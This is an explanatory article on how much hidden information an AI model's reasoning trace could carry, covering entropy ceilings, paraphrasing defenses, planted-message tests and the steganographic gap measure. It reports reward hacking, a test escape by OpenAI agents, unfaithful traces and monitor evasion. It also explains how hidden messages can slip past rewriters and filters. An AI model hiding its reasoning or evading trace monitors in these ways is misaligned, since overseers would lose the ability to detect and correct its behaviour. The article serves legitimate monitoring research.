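# Keeping AI reasoning traces readable and bounding the hidden information they can carry

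## What can be hidden in a model's written reasoning?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then draws one and appends it. Around 2022 researchers found that models solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Those steps are called the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Developers now train some models specifically to work this way, and a trace can run to tens of thousands of words.

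People read these traces to catch misbehaviour that the final answer does not show, and they increasingly use other models to do the reading. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gives the example of models writing "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. Traces also help people investigate incidents afterwards. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an outside inquiry, wrote that a lack of traces would have badly hampered it, according to *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (Infobae, 2026). *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that drew on interviews with 25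 experts, calls the trace the most informative signal that monitors currently have.

All of this assumes that the words mean what they appear to mean. A trace might also carry hidden bits, which are information that reaches the model itself or an accomplice but that the intended reader does not recover. If it does, finding nothing wrong in the trace proves much less than it seems to.

### Why the wording is free

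The trace is part of the model's computation. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, in which each token passes through a fixed stack of layers and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can reach the early layers only through a token that the model writes and the next pass reads. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to go through the trace, which serves as working memory. For example, a model adding 17, 26, 38 and 45 may write 43, then 81, then 126, and later passes can use each sum.

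Korbak and colleagues add that humans can, by default, understand a model's written reasoning. This claim has weaker support than the point about working memory, which follows from the architecture. Pretraining on human text gives a model a strong tendency to use words as people do, but the architecture would work just as well if tokens had taken on quite different meanings.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning can weaken a model's habit of reasoning in readable English. The model writes a trace and an answer to, say, a mathematics problem, a program checks only the answer, and training raises the probability of the tokens that led to correct answers. A clear derivation and a page of private abbreviations earn the same reward if they lead to the same correct number. Leaving the trace unscored has a benefit, because training then puts no direct pressure on the model to make the trace look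 well behaved, and Korbak and colleagues warn that scoring it could make it a less faithful record. But leaving it unscored also removes the pressure that kept it readable. They cite earlier experiments in which models trained on outcome rewards moved away from legible English, which is known as language drift.

Readers can see drift happening, but *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (Ray, 2022), an early paper to raise the concern about hidden information, described a change they would miss. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent, such as a photograph or a letter. Ray pointed out that language leaves room for it because a writer can choose between phrases that mean roughly the same thing, such as "I'm hungry" and "I could use a snack". Suppose that a system sees a useful clue at the first step of a task and then loses access to it. Its choices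 between equivalent phrasings are random at first, but some happen to match the clue, and traces with these matches succeed slightly more often. Developers train the system on its successful traces, which strengthens the match until the phrasing carries the clue to later steps without any human noticing. Ray stressed that this can happen without any intention to deceive.

One commenter on the post asked why a model would ever benefit from hiding information in its reasoning, since it can simply write down any relevant fact. This objection seems right for an ordinary mathematics problem. The same commenter was more worried about cases where a model takes notes on a passage and must later answer questions from the notes alone. The problem is more serious still when training penalizes the model for stating the fact openly.

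In the first demonstration, Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, taught a model a simple code on a toy task. The model could use the code to work out which answer would flatter the user's opinions without showing that reasoning in the trace. Because they supplied the code themselves, the experiment showed that a model can use one, but not whether ordinary training would produce one. They also noted evidence that the models of 2023 were not sensitive to the exact phrasing of their traces on mathematics and logic problems, which made it unlikely that those models were hiding anything there.

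### Four behaviours that share a name

"Steganography" has since come to mean several different things. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) distinguish them in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*. The distinction matters because people often cite evidence about one as evidence about another.

Steganographic messaging is the simplest case, because the model already has the information and only needs to conceal it. For example, a model's instructions might mention that an audit falls on a Thursday. The model then writes a holiday packing list and arranges the items so that a second model can read the day from their order. Writing the list does not help the first model work anything out.

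In encoded reasoning, the model works something out step by step in a form that readers cannot follow, without disguising it as innocent text. For example, a model might add up a restaurant bill by writing a few lines of nonsense syllables, followed by the correct total. The syllables hold the running sum, and the model reads them back each time it adds a dish. Anyone looking at this trace can tell at once that the syllables serve some purpose, even without knowing what it is.

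In steganographic reasoning, a model carries out a computation in text that appears to be about something else. For example, it could add up a bill while writing sensible advice on pruning roses, with some feature of each sentence encoding the running total that the model uses in the next sentence. This kind of hidden reasoning would damage monitoring the most, because a reader can't see the computation and has no reason to suspect it.

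A trace can also mislead when it contains nothing to decode. For example, a model might pick option C because a note in the prompt recommended it, then write three paragraphs of chemistry that arrive at C. Such a trace is unfaithful, meaning that it gives a wrong account of what produced the answer. Anthropic measured this in 2025 by slipping hints into test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases in which it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, as Exame reported in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava challenged this measure in July 2026. They showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in the trace, and that for some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Odd wording is even less harmful, since a line like "43,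 plus, hmm, 81, yes yes, carry" is poor English but conceals nothing.

An unfaithful trace can be legible without being monitorable. Legibility is how well a given reader can follow a trace, and monitorability is how well someone reading it can predict or detect a specified behaviour. The three paragraphs of chemistry are perfectly legible, but they are useless to a monitor looking for models that copy answers from hints.

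Authors do not agree on these names, which makes older results easy to misread. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues, 2025) used "steganographic reasoning" for a model that passes information to its future self through an encoded trace. Schulz and colleagues classify that result as encoded reasoning because the text was not made to look innocent. Schulz's earlier paper, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), treated steganography as one form of encoded reasoning. In a post on *NEST*, a project that tested models for hidden reasoning, Karpov objects that existing claims of steganographic traces do not separate steganography from ciphers and other practices in which nothing is truly hidden.

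Under the strict definition, nobody had observed steganographic reasoning in a production model when Schulz and colleagues wrote in September 2026. The newest work, *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (Shiromani and colleagues, 4 December 2026), which Schulz co-wrote, still discusses it as a hypothetical capability to test for. Schulz and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the absence: current training puts little direct pressure on models to hide anything in their traces, models may lack sufficient control over what they write there, or the skill may be hard to learn. Their own experiments support the third.

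Lack of control is a weaker explanation than it was at the start of 2026. OpenAI tested on more than 13,000 tasks whether its models could follow instructions to alter their own traces. When traces ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, but GPT-6 Astra managed 60.9%, according to Financial Express in *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. OpenAI also says that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades trace monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But these results fall short of steganographic reasoning, because leaving a forbidden topic out of a trace, or cutting the trace short, does not require the model to compute one thing while writing about another. AISI also found that recent models struggle to keep specified content out once a trace reaches tens of thousands of words,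 as 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

### Counting in bits

Claims about how much a trace could hide need a unit, and information theory supplies it. Take a writer who at a certain point in an argument puts either "so" or "thus", each half the time. The entropy of the choice is the average uncertainty about which word will come:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of each word. If two words are equally likely, the sum is one bit, so the writer has one bit of free choice. If the writer uses "so" nine times in ten, the choice is easier to predict and the entropy drops to 0.47 bits. Ten independent choices, each between two equally likely words, give ten bits, enough to identify one of 1,024 messages.

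Entropy limits how much hidden information a text can carry, but it doesn't measure how much the text does carry. Mutual information measures that, as the number of bits by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a writer tosses a fair coin in private and writes "so" for heads and "thus" for tails. The word reveals the coin completely, so the mutual information between them is one bit. If the writer ignores the coin and picks each word half the time, the mutual information is zero, although the text looks the same and the word's entropy is still one bit. If the writer follows the coin nine times in ten and uses the other word the rest of the time, each word reveals 0.53 bits about the coin.

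High mutual information does not by itself indicate concealment. The partial sums 43 and 81, for example, are highly informative about the total 126, but they are in plain view. Information is hidden only relative to a reader who fails to recover it. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) bases its measure, the "steganographic gap", on the difference between what one reader can use and what another can.

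The remaining quantity compares two writers. KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

If Q is the even-handed writer and P is the one who writes "so" nine times in ten, then D(P‖Q) is 0.53 bits and D(Q‖P) is 0.74, so the order matters. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) The formula depends only on probabilities, not on meaning. As a commenter on Ray's post pointed out, if a reference model is equally likely to write "My stomach is grumbling" and "I could use a snack", a model that always writes the first has diverged from it, however similar the two phrases seem to a human.

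The coin-tossing writer's text can have a divergence of zero or one bit from the even-handed writer's, depending on whether the calculation takes the secret coin toss into account. Someone who looks at many of the coin-tossing writer's arguments without seeing the coin finds the two words equally often and computes a divergence of zero. Someone who knows that a particular toss came up heads compares a writer certain to use "so" with one who would use it half the time, and computes a divergence of one bit.

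### Scrambling the text, shaping the writer, bounding the channel

The obvious defense is to have a second model paraphrase the trace, keeping its apparent meaning, and have the first model continue from the paraphrase. This removes messages encoded in word choices, such as "so" versus "thus", but not those encoded in the meaning of the sentences. A commenter on Ray's post proposed an early version of the idea, and Roger and Greenblatt developed it as a defense the following year.

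Developers can change how the model writes its trace instead of paraphrasing the trace afterward. They can penalize the model during training for text whose probability has moved away from a frozen reference model's (a KL penalty), though Ray's scenario already included such a penalty and Ray expected hidden information to get past it. They can also reward reasoning that a weaker model or a person can follow, or restrict the language, the format or the way the system samples tokens. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes one of the newest attempts, which rewards a trace for its mutual information with the model's own output. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose traces had become less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all three. The open question for every method of this kind is whether training changes what the model uses the trace for or only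 how the trace reads.

The other alternative is to leave the model unchanged and bound how much hidden information its text could carry. Ray leaned this way in 2022, replying to the proposed defenses that demonstrating and measuring the phenomenon should come first. A bound is attractive because nobody has to guess the code. If a passage leaves the model ten bits of free choice, no code can get eleven bits of information through it. But it is hard to establish the number of bits, which requires the model's actual probabilities, and to decide how many would be enough to do harm.

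Neither alternative covers reasoning that never appears in the text. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reviews work in which researchers could read a model's final answer from its internal activations long before a monitor could detect it in the trace. Models are also becoming able to do more of this unwritten reasoning. AISI estimated how long a strong student would need for the hardest mathematics problems that models can solve without writing any steps. 凤凰网 reports the figures as about 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and at most about 6 minutes for the models tested before it. A model can solve such problems without hiding any information in the trace, so limiting what the trace can carry would not prevent it from solving them unseen.

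## How many hidden bits could a reasoning trace carry at most?

The number of possible texts limits how much information a trace can hide, whatever secret code the model uses. A recipient can tell two hidden messages apart only if they produce different texts. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⁿ possible texts of n tokens, so a text of that length can carry at most n × log₂ V bits. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this is about 16.6 bits per token, so a trace of 10,000 tokens could carry at most about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes.

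No readable trace comes close to this limit. A writer could reach it only by using every token in the vocabulary equally often at every position, which produces gibberish. In ordinary English, for example, the word after "the square root" is almost always "of". A more useful limit counts only the choices that remain in text a model would actually write.

### Adding up the entropy

Entropy measures that freedom, and the chain rule of information theory gives the entropy of a whole trace as a sum over its tokens. For tokens T₁ to Tₙ written in reply to a prompt X:

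H(T₁, …, Tₙ | X) = Σ H(Tᵢ | X, T₁, …, Tᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the average uncertainty about the next token, given the prompt and everything written so far. For example, suppose a writer opens a sentence with "so" or "thus", each half the time, and adds "then" half the time after "so" but never after "thus". The first choice has one bit of entropy. The second has one bit after "so" and none after "thus", or half a bit on average, so the total is 1.5 bits. Researchers estimate the same sum for a language model by generating text with it and adding up the entropy of its probabilities at each token.

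If hidden information leaves the distribution of the text unchanged, it can't exceed the text's entropy. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) gives a short proof. The paper is about how someone who controls a company's servers could smuggle out a model's weights inside its replies, but the proof applies to any text. It uses Claude Shannon's 1948 result that you can compress text with entropy H to about H bits on average, and no further without losing some of it. Suppose a text with 100 bits of entropy always delivered a random message of 120 bits. The sender could compress the text to about 100 bits, and the recipient could restore it and decode the message. That would compress 120 random bits to about 100, which Shannon's result rules out. A key that the two sides agreed on beforehand doesn't raise the limit, because it contains no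 information about the message.

The limit of 1.5 bits per sentence holds only if the writer keeps to the usual distribution of openings. In the example, the writer uses "thus" half the time, and "so" and "so then" a quarter of the time each. Using all three equally often could carry log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per sentence, but "thus" would then appear a third of the time instead of half, and a reader could notice the change over many sentences. A writer who doesn't care about being noticed can carry more bits by using more unusual text, until only the vocabulary limits the amount.

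The ceiling is also an average, so a single unlikely trace can carry more bits than that. An opening that appears a quarter of the time can encode two bits, and a rarer one can encode more.

### From 783 bits to a full trace

In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt measured the entropy of answers by Llama 2, a chat model Meta released in 2023. They took one answer to each of 256 general instructions and added up the entropy token by token. The answers averaged 1,274 bytes and 783 bits of entropy, or 0.61 bits per byte. Answers to mathematics questions averaged 807 bytes and 521 bits, or 0.65 bits per byte.

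A token of English text is typically about four bytes long, so 0.61 bits per byte is roughly 2.5 bits per token. At that rate, a trace of 10,000 tokens has about 25,000 bits of entropy. This is 15% of the maximum the vocabulary allows, but still about three kilobytes, enough for a page of ordinary text at one byte per letter.

Llama 2 was not a reasoning model, and its answers were short. *Shorthand for Thought* (Zhao, Land and colleagues, 2026) provides a better figure, based on 115 million tokens written by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The paper aimed to shorten traces by turning stock phrases such as "Let's check" into single tokens, so it measured the entropy of those phrases separately. Tokens inside them averaged about 1.06 bits and all others 1.27. The weighted average is about 1.24 bits per token, compared with the maximum of 17.2 bits that the model's vocabulary allows.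 A trace of 10,000 tokens would therefore have about 12,400 bits of entropy, half the estimate from Llama 2.

The ceiling depends on the length of the trace as much as on the rate. QwQ-32B wrote an average of 4,441 tokens per problem on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics questions, and 14,082 on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition for American school students. If the rate was the same for both, the ceiling for an average trace is about 5,500 bits on MATH-500 and about 17,500 on the AIME.

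### Where the entropy sits

Entropy is spread very unevenly across tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined more than a million tokens that the reasoning model Qwen3-8B produced while solving AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had more than 0.672. (The figures appear to be in nats, which would put the second threshold at just under one bit.) *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 45.9 million tokens from three models trained on DeepSeek R1's output. The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total. If QwQ-32B's traces are similar, nearly all of the 12,400 bits are in about 4,000 tokens, at roughly three bits each.

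Wang and colleagues found that the most predictable tokens were word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. The least predictable were words such as "wait", "however", "suppose" and "assume", which often determine where the reasoning goes next, so choosing between them is usually more than a choice between synonyms. A model that used most of its ceiling to hide a message would therefore have to let the message affect which approaches it tried and when it checked its work, as well as its wording. It is hard to say how much of the ceiling comes from the wording and how much from the course of the reasoning. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds no consensus on whether high-entropy tokens mark real forks in the reasoning or only the model's uncertainty.

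### What training does to it

Reinforcement learning usually lowers the entropy. Most of the tokens it rewards were already likely, so training concentrates the model's probability on them further. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models on mathematics and programming without trying to preserve entropy. It fell to nearly zero, and 73% of the fall came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. They also showed that rewarding an unlikely token raises the entropy.

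Later papers report similar drops in entropy. In *iGRPO* (2026), the entropy of a seven-billion-parameter model fell from 2.45 to 0.42 nats per token (3.5 to 0.6 bits) under a standard training method. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, by which point the agent had stopped exploring.

| Text | Bits per token | Ceiling for 10,000 tokens |
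| --- | --- | --- |
| Any sequence from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 16.6 | 166,000 bits |
| Llama 2 answers (at four bytes per token) | 2.5 | 25,000 bits |
| QwQ-32B traces | 1.24 | 12,400 bits |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B before reinforcement learning | 3.5 | 35,000 bits |
| The same model afterwards | 0.6 | 6,000 bits |

The 7B model's starting figure is nearly three times QwQ-32B's. I would not read much into such gaps between models, because the prompts and sampling settings affect the result.

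Training does not always reduce entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) saw the usual entropy collapse under default settings. Most such training limits how far one update can raise or lower a token's probability. When they relaxed only the limit on increases, so that unlikely but successful tokens could gain more, entropy stopped collapsing and even rose. In another run they held entropy near its starting level, and the model ended up more accurate on AIME problems than one whose entropy had collapsed. Developers therefore have a reason besides monitoring to keep entropy high, so we can't count on training to lower the maximum number of hidden bits.

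Reinforcement learning also mostly preserves the positions where a model can choose freely among tokens. Wang and colleagues compared a model before and after training and found that about 87% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were the same.

### Messages that no test can detect

An upper limit on hidden bits matters more if someone can get close to it without being detected. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, gave the standard definition of undetectability. An observer sees a text and must decide whether it came from the distribution C of innocent texts or the distribution S of texts with hidden messages. Cachin measured security by the KL divergence D(C‖S). If the divergence is zero, the two distributions are identical and the system is perfectly secure, because no test of the text can beat guessing, however much computing power the observer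 has.

If the writer with three openings uses all three equally often, they gain 0.085 bits per sentence over the entropy ceiling but also create a divergence of 0.085 bits per sentence. That divergence is too small to notice in one sentence, but over 100 independent sentences it adds up to 8.5 bits. An observer who knows both distributions and counts how often "thus" appears would then identify the writer correctly about 95% of the time.

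Published schemes come close to the entropy ceiling without changing the model's output distribution. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) reports using around 100% of the entropy at zero divergence. The ceiling is therefore close to what an ideal sender could achieve. But these schemes are programs that work with the model's exact probabilities and use a key shared with the recipient. To do the same in its own trace, a model would have to carry out the encoding within its own computation, and the ceiling doesn't show whether it could.

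### Whose uncertainty counts

Such a program picks each token based on the message, but a language model writing its own trace only assigns the probabilities, and a separate sampling routine draws the token. If the model gives "so" and "thus" a probability of one half each, chance decides between them, and the model cannot put a message into that choice. To hide information there, the model has to make one word more likely depending on the message, which lowers the entropy of the token.

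An operator can remove all randomness from sampling by always taking the most probable token or by fixing the seed that generates the random numbers. Rinberg and colleagues note that sampling with a fixed seed should be reproducible, although differences in hardware and software often prevent this in practice. When sampling is reproducible, the prompt and the seed determine the whole trace, so its entropy is zero and the formula above would put the ceiling at zero bits.

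Yet such a trace can carry a result that its reader has not worked out. In Roger and Greenblatt's flattery task, the model had to work out which of 18 presidential elections the prompt was hinting at, and they taught it a code for signalling that election through innocuous wording. With the code, the model matched the user's views 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered directly. Training it on the same wordings chosen at random brought no improvement, so the gain came from the signal. The prompt determines the correct election, so a model that follows the code perfectly has no choice of signal. But a reader who has not worked out the election can learn up to 4.2 bits from the signal, because there are 18 possible answers.

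For a reader who has not seen the prompt, information theory handles this without difficulty. The total uncertainty about a trace T splits into two parts:

H(T) = H(T | X) + I(T; X)

The first part is the randomness left in the trace once the prompt X is known, and the second is the mutual information between trace and prompt. Removing the randomness sets the first part to zero and leaves only the second.

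However, most monitors see the prompt, so the formula no longer helps. Suppose a prompt contains a chess position with 32 legal moves, only one of which wins. A strong model finds the move and signals it in a trace about something else. The position determines the winning move, so someone with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from the signal. A weaker monitor that considers all 32 moves equally likely would be missing five bits. Shannon's measures ignore how much computation it takes to work something out, so *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* instead starts from what a particular reader can use.

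Entropy can therefore fall during reinforcement learning whether a model loses a place to hide information or starts using it. Suppose a model starts out writing "so" and "thus" equally often. One training run teaches it always to write "so". Another teaches it to write "so" when a running total is even and "thus" when it is odd. In both runs, the token's entropy under the model's own probabilities falls from one bit to zero. The first model can no longer hide a bit in this word choice, while the second uses it to reveal whether the total is even or odd. Across many problems, a reader who doesn't know the second model's rule still sees each word about half the time. The measurements by Cui and colleagues cannot distinguish these cases, because they record only how certain the model is of its next token.

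If a trace must pass as an ordinary draw from the distribution a particular reader expects, the entropy of that distribution limits how much the trace can hide from that reader, however certain the writing model was of each token. When Zhao and colleagues had a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, predict the same QwQ-32B traces, its average uncertainty was about 1.9 bits per token, compared with 1.24 for QwQ-32B itself. Over 10,000 tokens, that raises the ceiling from 12,400 bits to 19,000. One model will naturally be less sure of another's habits, so the extra 6,600 bits are not evidence of anything hidden. But they show that an entropy ceiling depends on both the writer and the reader. Only the vocabulary ceiling holds for every reader, and at 166,000 bits it is too high to rule out much.

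## How is hidden information measured once a defense is in place?

An entropy ceiling applies to unaltered text. If a second model rewrites the trace, or a filter rejects suspicious passages, less hidden information gets through. Researchers can't calculate the reduction from entropy alone, because it depends on where in the text the information was hidden. They therefore plant messages of known size and measure how much of them a recipient can still recover.

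### Planting a message

Roger and Greenblatt built this kind of test from three programs. An encoder receives a question and a random string of bits, and writes an answer to the question with the bits hidden inside. A defender rewrites the answer, trying to keep the meaning and remove everything else. A decoder reads the rewritten answer and guesses the bits. Because the bits are random, the decoder can do better than chance only if some information about them survived the rewriting.

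GPT-4 also scores the answers, before and after rewriting, by comparing them with a reference answer. Without these scores, the defender could remove every hidden bit by deleting the text, and the encoder could hide thousands of bits in gibberish. Roger and Greenblatt reason that training would eliminate a scheme that made a model's answers noticeably worse.

In most of the tests, GPT-4 wrote the answers and the weaker GPT-3.5 rewrote them. The rewriting model has to be weak because one able to read the hidden message might preserve it. In some tests, a program hid the message by adjusting a model's token probabilities, as watermarking software does, and in others a model was instructed to hide it.

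To turn the guesses into bits, Roger and Greenblatt counted how often the decoder recovered the entire message. If the message has n bits and the decoder gets all of them right in a fraction f of attempts, the estimated capacity is:

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

Before the decoder guesses, there are n bits of uncertainty about a random message. The other two terms are the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The guess is right with probability f. If it is wrong, the formula treats the other 2ⁿ − 1 strings as equally likely.

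If the decoder recovers a 30-bit message one time in ten, the capacity is 30 − 0.33 − 27.14, or about 2.5 bits. As a quick check, 30 × 0.1 gives 3 bits, and about half a bit is lost because the recipient doesn't know which guesses to trust.

The average of 2.5 bits per answer describes a steady flow of information, but it can mislead because one message in ten still arrives with all 30 bits. A model could therefore pass on a single 30-bit message by trying repeatedly until one attempt got through.

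### Three bits per kilobyte

Before any rewriting, some schemes hid several bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. Rewriting brought almost all schemes below 2 bits per answer, and only those that damaged the answers most got more than 1 bit through. According to the post on *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, the answers were around 750 bytes long, so 2 bits per answer is 2.7 bits per kilobyte, which the paper rounds up to 3.

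The defense worked best when GPT-3.5 also saw the question and kept only what was relevant to that question. On mathematics questions, this preserved almost all of GPT-4's advantage over the answers GPT-3.5 wrote by itself. On general instructions, rewriting lowered scores by 8% even when the answers contained no hidden message.

At 3 bits per kilobyte, a 40-kilobyte trace (about 10,000 tokens) could carry 120 hidden bits. That is enough for 15 letters at one byte each, and is about 1% of the entropy ceiling for a QwQ-32B trace of that length. Whether 120 bits is enough to do harm depends on the task.

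The calculation also assumes that someone rewrites the trace piece by piece and that the model continues from the rewritten text. If the model continues from its original words, rewriting a copy for the monitor doesn't limit what the model can pass to itself. Roger and Greenblatt think their results could apply to traces divided in this way, but they expect hidden reasoning within a single short trace to be hard to prevent, because it is difficult to rewrite only a few tokens at a time.

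### Why the figure is not a bound

The true capacity could be lower than 3 bits per kilobyte, because the test encoders had advantages that a model might lack. People can spend hundreds of hours designing these programs. The programs could run calculations too long for one pass through a model, and the encoder and decoder could share a code set beforehand. Roger and Greenblatt suggest that future tests could remove some of these advantages by training a model to use the encoding schemes.

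The true amount could also be higher, because a model trained for a long time with reinforcement learning might exploit regularities of language that no human designer knows about. Roger and Greenblatt write that human schemes stop being a realistic upper limit once AI systems are much better than people at inventing them. Developers could ask those systems to build the test schemes, but a misaligned system might not try its best. The tests also left out tricks aimed at the rewriting model, such as instructions to copy a passage unchanged, on the assumption that developers would train it to resist them.

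The formula itself underestimates hidden information because it counts a message with a single wrong bit as completely lost. Suppose each of 30 bits has an independent 90% chance of arriving correctly. All 30 arrive correctly in only 4% of attempts, so the formula gives about 1 bit. The true capacity is about 16 bits, which a sender could approach by adding redundancy to the message. Roger and Greenblatt tried two other estimates that give credit for partly correct messages, and their results changed little. The error was therefore probably small for their schemes, but it could be large for a scheme that garbles messages only slightly.

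A later experiment got more hidden information past paraphrasing. Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite sentences from a novel so that each carried three hidden bits. The decoder got 95.7% of sentences right before another model paraphrased them and 54.8% after, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Shportko used the 2023 formula to estimate about 39 bits per kilobyte before paraphrasing and 14 after. These figures are rough, because he combined the number of bits in a kilobyte with the success rate for a single sentence. Applied to one sentence at a time, the formula gives a capacity of 2.6 bits per sentence before paraphrasing and 0.7 after. Shportko also didn't score the quality of the sentences, so his encoder had more freedom than those of Roger and Greenblatt. Even so, the figure of 3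 bits per kilobyte applies to a particular set of schemes and rewriters, and other combinations can exceed it.

### Filters that catch some messages

A message can survive rewriting when the rewriter doesn't recognize it as one. For example, a made-up name looks like a fact worth keeping. Roger and Greenblatt estimate how much gets through if each of the two sides independently notices an n-bit message a fraction q of the time. The result is about nq(1 − q) bits, which is n times the chance that one side spots the message and the other misses it.

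If each side detects a 30-bit message half the time, an average of 7.5 bits get through. If each detects it 90% of the time, the average is 2.7 bits, which is still more than got through with almost any scheme in the main tests. The average also grows with message length, so a 300-bit message detected at the same 90% rate would get 27 bits through.

Roger and Greenblatt therefore added a filter. GPT-3.5 rated how suspicious each answer looked, and answers above a threshold counted as failures. This ruled out the most blatant schemes. They then let the encoder check each answer against the filter before sending it and replace suspicious answers with ordinary ones. With this change, one scheme still got an average of 2 bits past the rewriter, with no penalty for suspicion and only a small loss of quality.

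### Signals in the meaning

A rewriter that preserves meaning also preserves any signal that is part of the meaning. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues tested this in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* by training a model to write summaries of loan applications that signalled whether the applicant was English or Welsh. They tried six kinds of signal, two each in the formatting, wording and content. The right loan decision depended on the applicant's nationality. Before the summaries were rewritten, the trained decoder made the right decision every time.

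A gentle rewriter left five of the six signals largely intact. A more aggressive one cut the decoder's accuracy on the formatting and wording signals to between 38% and 74% (guessing would give about 50%), but accuracy on the two content signals stayed at 95% and 100%. The aggressive rewriter also damaged the facts in 16% of the summaries a model checked, in one case turning annual expenses into monthly ones.

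Each summary carried only one bit, which is within the 2023 figure. The result matters more for interpreting tests that find no hidden information. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 for encoded reasoning by training copies of an earlier version of the model on either its original traces or paraphrased ones. If the copies perform equally well, the original wording may have contained nothing important, or the hidden information may have survived the paraphrasing.

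### Comparing two readers

A more basic limitation of planting messages is that the researchers have to supply the code, so they learn how well a defense handles their own schemes but not whether a particular model is hiding anything. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues instead start with a trace that may contain an unknown code. They give the trace to two readers and compare how much it helps each of them.

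They measure this help as usable information, adapting an idea that Xu and colleagues published in 2020. An encrypted report contains just as much Shannon information as the original, but it is useless to someone without the key. So usable information depends on what a particular kind of reader can do with a text:

usable information = best score with the text − best score without it

The score can measure anything the auditor cares about, such as the share of questions answered correctly. "Best" means the best this kind of reader can achieve with its abilities and computing power.

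One reader, the receiver, may know the code. For a reasoning trace, the receiver is usually the model that wrote it. The other, the sentinel, is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. The steganographic gap is the difference between them:

gap = usable information for the receiver − usable information for the sentinel

Suppose a model writes traces for 100 questions. When it has to answer immediately, it gets 40 right without the traces and 90 with them, a gain of 50 percentage points. The sentinel gets 30 right without them and 40 with them, a gain of 10 points. The gap between these gains is 40 points. Dividing it by the receiver's 50-point gain gives a normalized gap of 0.8, which means that the sentinel gains four fifths less from the traces than the model that wrote them.

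Measuring this gap works where Shannon's measure fails, when the prompt fully determines the hidden result but the monitor can't work it out. It also doesn't require a sample of traces without hidden information for comparison. However, the gap doesn't measure hidden information in bits. It can be large when a single hidden bit decides the answer, and it is zero when a long hidden message doesn't affect the score.

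### What the gap detected

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues tested the measure on traces in which they had planted the concealment or trained a model to produce it. In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-14B wrote traces for mathematics and other problems. The receiver saw the original trace, and the sentinel saw a copy in which a simple cipher had scrambled some of the words. When the receiver and sentinel were the same model, the normalized gap rose smoothly from 0, with no words scrambled, to 1, with all of them scrambled.

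With a smaller model as the sentinel, the gap was negative when few words were scrambled. The smaller model did worse on its own, so a mostly readable trace helped it more than it helped the stronger one. A weak sentinel can therefore hide a real gap, or create a false one if it fails to follow difficult reasoning that the writer did not try to conceal. Comparing sentinels of different strengths helps to tell these cases apart.

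In another experiment, three models learned to track a series of coin flips using zero, two or four code words. When the model without code words read the four-word model's traces, the normalized gap was 0.92. The gap was 0.29 when the two-word model read those same traces, and 0.70 when the model without code words read the two-word model's traces. The reading model lacked two code words in each of the last two cases, so counting the unfamiliar words would not have predicted how much it could understand.

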